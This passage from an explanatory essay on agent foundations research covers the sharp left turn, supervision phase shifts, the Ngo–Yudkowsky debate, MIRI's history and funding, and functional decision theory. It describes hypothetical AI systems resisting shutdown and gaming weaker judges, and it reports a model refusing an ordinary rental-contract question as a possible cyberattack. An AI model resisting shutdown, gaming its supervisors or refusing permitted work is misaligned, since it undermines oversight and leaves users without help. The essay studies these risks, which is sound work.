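In the product, $A$ is 0.25, and $T$ is 1 because Dewey asked only about mature work. For the product to be 0.10, $F \times G$ must be about 0.4. If the work had only an even chance of maturing in time, $T$ would be 0.5 and the product would be 0.05.

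Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of 2017. Developers still build the leading systems by training neural networks, so someone who reasons as Dewey did should probably use a lower $A$ today.

### A pessimist and an optimist

The inputs below are illustrations, not anyone's published estimates. The last column gives the optimist's answer if the optimist adopts the pessimist's number for that factor alone.

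| Factor | Pessimist | Optimist | Optimist's answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$: trial and error fails | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.35% |
| $A$: the theory applies | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.30% |
| $T$: it is ready in time | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.09% |
| $G$: it adds to other work | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38% |
| $V$: the product | 4.05% | 0.15% | |

The pessimist's answer is 27 times the optimist's, and $F$ alone accounts for a factor of nine. $F$ matters most here because the two disagree about it most. If a sceptic put applicability, $A$, at 1%, it would matter more than $F$.

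Pessimism does not always favour the theory. Many pessimists also expect dangerous AI soon, and if this pessimist lowered $T$ to 0.01, the answer would fall to about 0.14%, slightly below the optimist's. But someone who expects most safety research to fail may find 4% better than any alternative.

### The sharp left turn

The best-known reason for a high $F$ is the sharp left turn, the hypothesis that capabilities will at some point generalize much further than alignment. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems follow instructions, let certain characters switch them off, and answer moral questions correctly, so the company decides that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes general enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without special training. Its skill at forming accurate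 beliefs carries over to the new fields, but its willingness to be switched off does not.

Soares argues that systems with different training will converge on similar abilities, because many different tasks reward the same ways of thinking well. Those abilities can serve almost any goal, and nothing pushes systems as strongly towards the goal their developers want. A system that plans well also has a reason to avoid shutdown, which works against its earlier training. None of this requires an AI to redesign itself, since humans far surpassed chimpanzees without being able to redesign their brains.

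If capable systems converge in this way, $A$ should be higher as well as $F$, because a general theory of agents might describe what they converge on. The hypothesis also affected how Soares judged other people's work. In a follow-up post, Soares reviewed current research proposals to explain why the problem was neglected.

One critic complained that nobody had clearly articulated the hypothesis, including Soares. Other researchers later tried to make it more precise by dividing it into three claims:

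- Capabilities will generalize to many domains.
- Alignment methods that worked before will fail during this transition.
- People will not be able to intervene, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice but can't find a solution.

They treated it as optional whether the change is sudden. Gradual progress therefore counts against only one version of the hypothesis.

It is also unclear what would count against the other versions. Soares said in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. A technical understanding of intelligence might, and so might seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he did not say which thresholds. This makes the hypothesis hard to test before it is too late, though it could still be true.

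Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), gives a more definite version. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can think of ideas, keep the ones that make sense and build on them without any new data. Byrnes expects the turn to come when AI can do this indefinitely in any subject, including those with no proof checker. Such an AI would keep discovering options that its training never covered. Experiments and failed plans would correct its false beliefs, but nothing comparable would correct its values.

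Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope argued that alignment should generalize further than capabilities, because knowing what you want is usually easier than working out how to get it. For example, a person can oppose engineering a plague without knowing how to do it. An AI that learns such preferences can apply them to things nobody can do yet, and can ask when it is unsure.

Byrnes replies that this assumes the AI's motivation to help will survive everything it later discovers. He leans towards pessimism but does not claim to know. In January 2025, he thought that publicly available models could not yet do much of this open-ended learning, so their good behaviour could not show whether that motivation would survive.

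### A phase shift past human level

Geoffrey Irving reaches a high $F$ by thinking about supervision. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he expected a "phase shift" as AI passes human level. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model has done good work, so they can reward the right things. After that, they often can't tell, and all the evidence of well-behaved models comes from before the shift.

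Irving's example is the board game Go. If developers train a program only against an opponent of fixed strength, it learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a stronger one. A model trained to satisfy a judge less capable than itself could likewise get better at satisfying the judge and worse at the real task.

According to Irving, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view when they discussed this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected good behaviour to generalize if developers trained a model on plenty of it and then scaled the model up. Irving's interviewer suggested that more capable models should generalize good behaviour better than older ones. Irving thought that might be true but did not want to rely on it. He had recently asked Claude Fable about his rental contract, and it had treated the question as a possible cyberattack.

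He thinks either could turn out to be right. Developers increasingly use models to help supervise training, so a model that starts out close enough to good behaviour might bring later versions even closer, while one that starts out cheating might move them further away.

Irving sees theory as a way to study situations that we cannot yet test experimentally, but one of his own examples shows how much we can learn from experiments. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Some dishonest debaters won with long, plausible arguments that contained a flaw neither side could find. Barnes discovered this problem by watching people debate, although it is easy to model theoretically.

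Someone who accepts the phase-shift argument may still put a low value on agent foundations. Resolution, the organization Irving co-founded, is also working on learning theory, complexity theory and methods for supervising stronger models. If one of these solves the problem, agent foundations will add less, so $G$ will be low even though $F$ is high.

### The Ngo–Yudkowsky debate

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI powerful enough to do difficult science must also be a general consequentialist, meaning that it searches for whatever actions will bring about a given result. Nate Soares moderated.

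Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. He thought that solving hard problems and gaining control over the world, like driving red and blue cars, require skills that overlap too much to separate. Even mathematicians choose subgoals and work towards them, using brains that evolved for tasks such as making hand axes and dealing with other people.

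Ngo thought humans were a misleading example because evolution had rewarded them for seeking power, whereas training on mathematics or science would reward it much less. He imagined an AI that could run experiments very well for a few days but would lose track of what it was doing over a month, because nobody had trained it to work for that long. Such systems might help to solve alignment before anyone built a dangerous one.

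Yudkowsky accepted that a system might prove theorems by combining a huge stock of memorized patterns with a lot of search. He thought science was more dangerous, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments. He also expected less than five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world if someone ran it with more computing power.

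This disagreement affects both $F$ and $A$. If Yudkowsky is right, both are high, because people will have little time to learn from safe systems and the dangerous ones will be more like the agents in the theory. If Ngo is right, both are lower. Multiplying separate estimates of the two would miss this connection.

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed Yudkowsky's older arguments about AI that repeatedly improves itself. Deep learning had since progressed rapidly without such self-improvement. Ngo suggested that consequentialism might similarly be a sound idea that matters less for what happens first. Yudkowsky answered that his older arguments had not been wrong about self-improvement, but that other things had happened sooner. Soares suggested that a key question was whether people would have a long period with AI that was not yet dangerous and could learn from it how to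 align the dangerous kind.

Ngo also predicted that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research while still far from fully general. Success at proving theorems does not by itself show that he was right, because Yudkowsky said in their written exchange that he was "pretty fine" with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. Yudkowsky was much less comfortable with the idea of AI designing advanced nanomachinery before then.

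Changes in training since 2021 weaken Ngo's case somewhat. He pointed out that GPT-3 could do some reasoning without being very agentic, and said he would be much less optimistic if language models had needed reinforcement learning in complex environments before they could reason. They didn't, but developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to improve their reasoning. Ngo also thought most of the risk of catastrophe came from open-ended reinforcement learning, which he considered a long way off, but training on long agent tasks is a step towards it.

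### Evidence on gradual and abrupt progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with about a 50% success rate, measuring length by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in METR's original data, this length doubled smoothly about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a commentary on the new estimates, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. METR warns that the estimates are very uncertain, and it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

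Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics, apparently because of models that reason at length before answering. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster says they had predicted that the best models would reach 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year, already above the long-run trend. A month later, they thought this prediction was too low.

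The clearest jump was in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on a combined index of cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) also found a step up, in a field where models were already improving quickly. It is less clear that the model's general capabilities jumped as much. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* (2026) reports one analysis in which the model broke Anthropic's own trend but not the trend across all companies. Another researcher questioned whether that analysis meant anything.

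Progress has therefore been fast and uneven, but it has not looked sudden. This is some evidence against the sudden version of the sharp left turn. However, steady improvement in one skill can greatly change what a system can do. Carl Shulman pointed out in the 2021 written exchange that AI could gain a lot from making fewer errors at each step of a long chain of reasoning. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will succeed about 90% of the time.

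A commenter argued that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the same alignment methods should keep working. Byrnes replied that people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains, so a smooth trend in the size or training of models may not show how far one of them could go by learning on its own. These capability measures also do not test whether good behaviour carries over to new situations.

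Faster progress leaves less time to finish the theory, which lowers $T$, and less time for trial and error, which raises $F$. The overall effect depends on which changes more. For example, if $F$ rose from 0.5 to 0.6 while $T$ fell from 0.3 to 0.15, the theory would lose 40% of its value even though the need for it had grown.

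## How progress is judged, and how academic fields have received the work

Estimates like these would be easier to make if researchers agreed on what progress in agent foundations looks like. They use several tests, each of which rewards some kinds of work and overlooks others:

| Test | What it rewards | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a problem that someone posed in advance | Answers that outsiders can recognize as answers | The discovery that the problem was badly posed |
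| A theorem that surprises people | Results that change what experts believe | Simple ideas that seem obvious afterwards |
| One concept replacing several | Understanding that is easy to pass on | Whether the concept fits anything real |
| A prediction confirmed on a real system | Contact with trained networks | Theories about systems that do not exist yet |
| Use by people outside the field | Ideas that help people with no stake in them | Work that is hard to read or ahead of its time |
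| Peer review | Correct proofs, clear writing and credit to earlier work | Importance for AI safety, which most referees are not asked about |

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reprints an email in which Eliezer Yudkowsky described how he judged progress in AI safety. He thought progress mainly meant clearer concepts. For example, people may begin by joking that it could be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch, and later see the open problem of how to make an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. Stuart Armstrong's original solution did not work, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because students who knew about it would avoid cruder mistakes.

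By this standard, a difficult proof may be a sign that researchers are still confused. Yudkowsky expected the ideas that end up in safe AI systems to be simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and reviewers to think they could have come up with them. But bad ideas can be simple and unimpressive too, so researchers need a further test, such as whether other people use the idea.

The field has at least one good example of solving a problem that outsiders already recognized. Two agents that learn about each other by Bayesian reasoning must each initially give some probability to what the other will actually do. But each agent's behaviour depends on its reasoning about the other, which tends to put that behaviour outside the possibilities the other considers. Jan Leike and MIRI's Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein presented a solution to this "grain of truth" problem at a refereed AI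 conference in 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* says that the solution resolved a longstanding open problem in game theory, though Leike was an associate of the institute.

Logical induction does well on surprise and on unifying ideas. MIRI already had one method that respected logical relations between claims and another that learned statistical patterns among them. Soares was surprised that their simplest versions were incompatible, and logical induction combined their advantages. The field's record of confirmed predictions is weaker. The best confirmed prediction about the inside of a trained network, the fractal of belief states, came from computational mechanics rather than MIRI's agenda.

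### MIRI's scores for its own work

Early in 2018 Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's agent foundations research, predicted how much progress it would make in each area that year. The scale ran from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable") and depended mainly on the most important result, so one large result counted for more than many small ones. Garrabrant's scores appeared in MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). The table also includes earlier years, with the prediction before the arrow and the score after it:

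| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 1 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
| Robust delegation | 3 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | – | – | – | 2 → 2 |
| Other | – | – | – | 2 → 2 |

The 2018 scores total 8, against a prediction of 12. However, they cover only published work, and MIRI kept more of its research private that year than Garrabrant had expected. MIRI warned readers not to judge its overall progress by the scores. It also ended this rare attempt to make theoretical research accountable, registering no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell how much it would disclose.

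MIRI pointed out that its earlier predictions look more accurate than they were. In 2016 its researchers expected little progress on how an agent can trust more powerful successors (a prediction of 1 and a score of 4) and more on tolerating programmers' errors (a prediction of 3 and a score of 1). The newer category of robust delegation combines these topics, so the two misses partly cancel out.

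The scores are also a poor guide to later influence. Subsystem alignment got only a 2 in 2018, mostly for a forthcoming paper on learned optimization that later gave machine learning researchers a vocabulary for networks that learn the wrong goal. MIRI's own staff chose the scale and awarded the scores, so a 5 is evidence that they were pleased with a result but not that anyone else could use it.

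### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy sought an outside opinion in 2016, when it was deciding how much money to give MIRI. It asked for MIRI's best recent work and received four papers and an unpublished result, logical induction, all of which were HRAD research. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff, to show what additional researchers might contribute.

The reviewers were four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two advisers and one or two of the outside academics read each paper. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it, after a presentation.

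The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarized the advisers' impression by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the judgement about potential "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable. But the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which now looks much more likely than it did in 2016.

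One substantive criticism came from an adviser, who pointed out that a reasoner that misses some patterns could be perfectly safe if it is suitably uncertain, while one that is guaranteed to be right eventually might be dangerous on a finite computing budget. Soares agreed that perfection was not the goal, and said the research used simple models to fill basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. He thought much of the disagreement came from MIRI's beliefs that smarter-than-human AI would be very hard to align without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first. So far, the evidence has gone against the second belief, since the leading systems are still trained neural networks.

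Soares had predicted how reviewers would respond. For one paper on logical uncertainty, he gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would be lukewarm and a 20% chance each of a good and a bad verdict. He also correctly predicted complaints that another paper ignored standard simplifications, but said he would be quite surprised if anyone found its result incorrect. One referee found several problems in that paper's proofs, though the referee suspected they could be fixed. Taylor then published clarifications. Soares gave only a 10% chance of a good verdict to a paper on how a proof-checking program can reason about a system like itself, but it was the only paper that impressed its outside reviewer.

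MIRI had also said that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the review is weak evidence. Suppose reviewers would be lukewarm 60% of the time if the progress was real and 80% of the time if it was not. A lukewarm review should then lower the probability of real progress from 50% to about 43%. But if MIRI could explain away an unfavourable review so easily, it needed to give outsiders another way to check its claims. In its response to the grant, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable and accepted that its explanations might have been weak.

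Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI \$1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it \$500,000. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI another \$3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, given its advisers' opinions, but it now thought the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. One expert's enthusiasm can justify a speculative grant for neglected research, but it is much less than acceptance by a field.

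### Lack of interest as evidence

Dewey argued in 2017 that if HRAD were good basic science, or applied to systems like those of the time, more AI researchers would have noticed. He considered whether they had ignored it for social reasons, since MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. But the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and had praised some of the work, which prejudiced people would be less likely to do. Despite MIRI's style and its position outside academia, researchers had also taken up other problems that MIRI helped to publicize, such as how to specify human values and how to build systems that accept correction.

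Dewey's best argument on the other side came from philosophy. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant advance, partly because a few philosophers who had studied it thought so and partly because he knew of no good objections. But few professional philosophers supported it. If they could overlook good work for social reasons, computer scientists might too. Dewey did not think the comparison held, because he had no similar expert support for HRAD as a whole. The argument also depends on whether the decision theory was such an advance, which philosophers have since had time to examine.

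### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a new rule for evaluating an agent's options. The formula for expected utility requires a probability $P_A(o)$ for each outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and theories of choice differ over what "if" means:

| Theory | What $P_A(o)$ means | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Parfit's hitchhiker |
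|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | How likely $o$ is, given the news that the agent does $A$ | Take one box | Do not smoke | Do not pay |
| Causal | How likely $o$ would be if someone made the agent do $A$ | Take both | Smoke | Do not pay |
| Functional | How likely $o$ would be if the agent's decision procedure had the output $A$ wherever it runs | Take one box | Smoke | Pay |

In Newcomb's problem, one box holds \$1,000 and a closed box holds either \$1 million or nothing. A reliable predictor has put the \$1 million in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the \$1,000 behind. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take only the closed box receive \$990,000 on average, and those who take both receive \$11,000. But the closed box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, so taking both always yields \$1,000 more than taking only the closed box.

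In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who can accurately predict whether someone stranded in the desert will pay once in town rescues them only if they will. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that their theory gets both these cases and Newcomb's problem right. In Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, the prediction depends on the same decision procedure as the agent's choice, so an agent following the theory takes that link into account. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent's decision procedure has no effect on whether the agent has the lesion, so the agent ignores the correlation between smoking and cancer.

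*Cheating Death in Damascus* presented the theory in a leading philosophy journal, The Journal of Philosophy (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). In the abstract of the earlier workshop version, Soares and Levinstein (2017) wrote that both older theories faced "fatal counterexamples". They dropped the word "fatal" from the abstract of the journal version.

Another journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's own paper. Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed it, had recommended major revisions and resubmission. He later published much of his report, along with a separate argument against the theory, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose a blackmailer will keep a secret that would ruin you in return for a single payment of \$1, and you will never face blackmail again. An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses to pay, because the blackmailer would probably have left alone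 someone who was sure to refuse. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, since the agent is already being blackmailed.

The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has a more extreme case. You must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs \$100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right box. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box even though you have seen the bomb and will die. This is because, before the prediction, a policy of always taking the left box has an expected cost of only a millionth of a cent, compared with \$100 for the right box, even if you would give \$10 quadrillion to avoid burning to death.

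Whether the theory "gets more utility" depends on whether we evaluate a policy before the prediction or an act after it. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might reasonably choose the policy that does best over an agent's lifetime. The engineer's question is closer to the one AI designers face, so the blackmail and bomb cases damage the theory less as a guide to design than as an account of rational choice. But Schwarz thinks the engineer would do better to build an ordinary causal reasoner that cares about other people or has enough pride to resist blackmail.

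A more serious problem for engineers is that the theory is incomplete. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so an agent has to imagine the function having an output that it does not have. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement, including that the closed box holds both a million dollars and nothing. The same difficulty leads the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the \$5. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of such impossible suppositions.

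MacAskill therefore calls the theory a "promissory note". He also considers a case in which Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. The predictor is not running the agent's procedure, so the theory seems to imply that the agent should take both boxes, although one-boxers still get richer. He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. A calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer might be computing something different, or it might just use a different notation. One defender answers that the test is whether knowing one machine's output would help you work out the other's, which does not depend on notation. This idea is promising but does not yet provide a formula for the missing probabilities.

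Dewey's comparison now looks weaker, because he wrote before these objections appeared and relied partly on there being no good ones. A critic of the theory has since said that no academic decision theorists accept it. A commenter replied that a significant share of philosophers working outside universities accept some version of it.

Academics have continued to study the underlying problem. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) appeared in the proceedings of the Amsterdam Colloquium. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) includes in each decision problem a function that specifies how the policies of copies and predictors depend on the agent's own. This makes the mathematics exact, but whoever poses the problem must supply the dependence that critics want the theory to explain.

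Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, cites Levinstein and Soares among the recent users of causal diagrams, but complains that they give no formal reason for saying which theory gets Newcomb's problem right. He makes the same complaint about James Joyce, a prominent academic defender of causal decision theory, so the criticism is not limited to outsiders. In response, he defines a performance measure and proposes a new theory that is optimal by that measure under certain assumptions.

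### Uptake of problems and of solutions

Philosophers have taken up the field's questions more readily than its answers. Elliott Thornley's theorems about shutdown and Christian Tarsney's about power both start from concerns MIRI helped publicize. J. Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad have criticized the claims about power, and Thorstad and Sven Neth published further work on shutdown and proxies in 2026. By Yudkowsky's standard this is real success, because more people now see the problems, but it does not mean that they accept MIRI's account of ideal agents.

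Computer scientists have accepted several of the theorems for publication. The work on self-reasoning proof checkers appeared at a conference on interactive theorem proving, and a shorter account of logical induction appeared in 2017 at TARK, a conference on reasoning about knowledge. Andrew Critch's work on cooperation between programs appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

Critch's work is on program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read one another's code. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and otherwise defects. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, this implication guarantees that such a proof exists. The programs therefore cooperate, but they defect against a program that always defects, so nobody can exploit them. MIRI listed a version in which modeling each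 other lowers the agents' payoffs as its largest public result on decision theory in 2018.

These results correctly answer clear questions, and referees are good at judging whether a result does that. But a correct result may not help with trained networks. A language model usually cannot prove anything about another model from its billions of parameters, so a theorem about programs that read each other's code does not apply directly to language models.

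Agent foundations researchers use utility theory, markets and equilibria from economics. One of MIRI's 2018 results, for example, uses correlated equilibria to analyse how logical inductors play games. There is much less sign that the field has influenced economics. The clearest contact with economists in MIRI's account of that year is a talk on logical induction at a joint workshop in economic theory. The grain of truth result should interest game theorists, but it was published at an AI conference.

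### Unpromising work or unfamiliar style

In 2022 Rice and Manheim wrote that none of the related academic disciplines had embraced or fully evaluated HRAD. Part of the reason is that MIRI chose problems that academics were unlikely to work on. Soares expected to find "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", and thought that a nonprofit should pursue such questions because they were often a poor fit for universities. Limited academic interest is therefore weaker evidence about the value of these problems than it would be for an ordinary research programme.

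MIRI also made its work harder to take up. By 2018 it kept new research private by default, so academics could not build on the results it withheld. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. Another commentator suggests that philosophers would have been more interested in functional decision theory if MIRI had presented it as a set of new puzzles rather than a clear advance. Much of the field's recent debate, including the posts by Alex Altair and Fernand0, still takes place on forums that are open to objections from anyone but have no editors who can require revisions.

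But style cannot explain everything. Schwarz denies that the journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares because they were outsiders, and mainly blames the paper's lack of clarity and accuracy. For example, it did not mention similar theories by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher. More importantly, philosophers did not adopt the theory even when it appeared in a respectable venue, The Journal of Philosophy, with an academic co-author. The theory lacks an account of impossible suppositions, which is enough to explain why they didn't.

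The case that the work is unpromising is stronger in machine learning. Researchers in that field readily adopt unfamiliar ideas that improve their systems, and they have had a decade to find a use for logical induction. They have found more use for the concept of learned optimization, which is less exact but concerns what training does to a network. Their neglect of the more exact theories is good evidence that those theories do not help with current systems. It is weaker evidence that the theories would not help with systems that can reason and cooperate in ways current ones cannot.

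## Funding, people and institutions since 2020

University departments have mostly not worked on agent foundations, so its researchers have depended on nonprofits and a few donors. MIRI was their best-known employer for about a decade, until its leaders concluded that the research would not produce results in time.

### MIRI's change of course

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a new, largely unpublished programme, which it hoped would find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory behind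 the programme.

Other MIRI researchers were still pursuing agent foundations in public, and this was not a verdict on their work. MIRI picked out two pieces of it as its most interesting of 2020. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames derive the border between an agent and its environment from how we choose to divide up a situation, rather than assuming a fixed one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering.

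MIRI expected to spend slightly more than \$7.4 million that year. Open Philanthropy had given it \$4.38 million, roughly two thirds of its donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given \$903,000, and all other donors had given about \$1.1 million.

In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published that January, MIRI explained why it had turned to policy and public communication in 2023. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected, which made an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development seem less hopeless.

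Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should find ways to enhance human intelligence and leave technical alignment to the smarter people who resulted, rather than attempt it at their present level of intelligence. Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and wanted it to use its experience in agent foundations to produce theory that could support regulation.

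MIRI's Agent Foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI made no effort to expand it. The team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In its newsletter that month, MIRI wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work yielding significant results soon enough. Senior staff considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group that was legally part of MIRI but had its own restricted funding, but decided it made the most sense to part ways.

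One reader of the newsletter was surprised. A pause in AI development is useful only if people use the extra time, so an organization that campaigns for one should want somebody to be working on the unsolved problems. The team lost its place at MIRI because two senior people no longer believed in the work. MIRI could probably have afforded to keep the team, since it reported reserves of \$16 million at the end of 2024, enough for about two years.

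In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured a grant, and he invited readers to support him monthly on Patreon. Much of his research time in the first half of 2024 had gone into MIRI's decision process, and later into grant and job applications. He also thought that secrecy had slowed MIRI's research significantly by depriving researchers of the feedback they would get from publishing. It had never been clear to him what would happen if the secret work succeeded.

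MIRI did not know whether the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund campaigning, but it ended up raising more than ever. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports \$1.8 million from about 350 donors, more than half of them new, and \$1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This fell well short of MIRI's \$6 million target, but an anonymous donor then gave \$2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave \$10 million. By then MIRI's communications and governance teams were both working towards an international halt, and researchers working on the theory of agents had to find other funders.

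### Small groups and their numbers

Tamsin Leake, who had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, founded Orthogonal, a European nonprofit, to work on QACI, a proposal for stating a goal so exactly that a superintelligence could safely pursue it. Leake expected significant progress within "months to years" and was looking for money to hire more people.

Dovetail, which Alex Altair leads with Alfred Harwood, has published unusually frank accounts of its spending and results. It began with a \$60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* lists 14 applicants and four fellows, who earned \$25 an hour. In about 1,000 hours of paid research, the fellows wrote explanations of other people's work and two posts with small original results, but no papers. Altair thought agent foundations takes longer than three months to produce anything useful, but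 also admitted to having produced no result in three years of research.

The group then won a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dovetail (2025) advertised for roughly four to six people at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year, for an initial ten weeks, with a year's extension for some. One suggested project was to prove the theorem that general agents contain world models, using a more plausible set of goals. Dovetail was recruiting again in April 2026, when the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) circulated its advertisement to mathematicians with or without experience in AI safety.

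Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is trying to use the theory of machine learning to build a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund to pay for a third researcher, but the appeal raised no money. Kosoy has also mentored newcomers through *Agent Foundations*, a track of the MATS research training programme. Since 2024, researchers from these and other groups have met at Iliad, a series of conferences on the mathematics of alignment.

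*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work on each line of research. It counts in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one:

| Line of research | Estimated full-time equivalents | Funders listed |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving |
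| Tiling agents (successors that keep their makers' goals) | 1–10 | None |
| Natural abstractions (concepts that different minds share) | 1–10 | None |
| Formal predictions of how advanced AI will behave | 1–10 | None |
| Proofs that a safety method works in the limit | 5–10 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Tests of what models can do | 100+ | Companies, governments and philanthropic funds |

The review also names eight people under agent foundations in general, without estimating their time. We can't add up the rows, because some people appear in several. Demski, for example, is one of the eight and also the only person named under tiling agents. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has about 620 full-time equivalents, and counts MIRI's research before its closure as 10. Agent foundations in the narrow sense was therefore probably no more than a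 few per cent of the field, and the departure of five people from one organization could change it a great deal.

### The Alignment Project

Public money arrived on a larger scale through the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research. OpenAI contributed \$7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the total as more than £27 million, so the company's share is about a fifth. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, and some recipients also get computing power and expert advice.

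At those sizes the fund can support at least a couple of dozen projects. They cover subjects such as computational complexity, game theory, economics, cryptography and cognitive science, which could bring in academics who would never have applied to MIRI. OpenAI stated that its money would not influence the selection. It said it was funding theory it does not direct because today's dominant methods may not scale, in which case research done outside the companies would matter more. The fund is not specific to agent foundations, so a project on cryptography or on how people judge arguments could win a grant without using any theory of what an agent is.

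### Resolution

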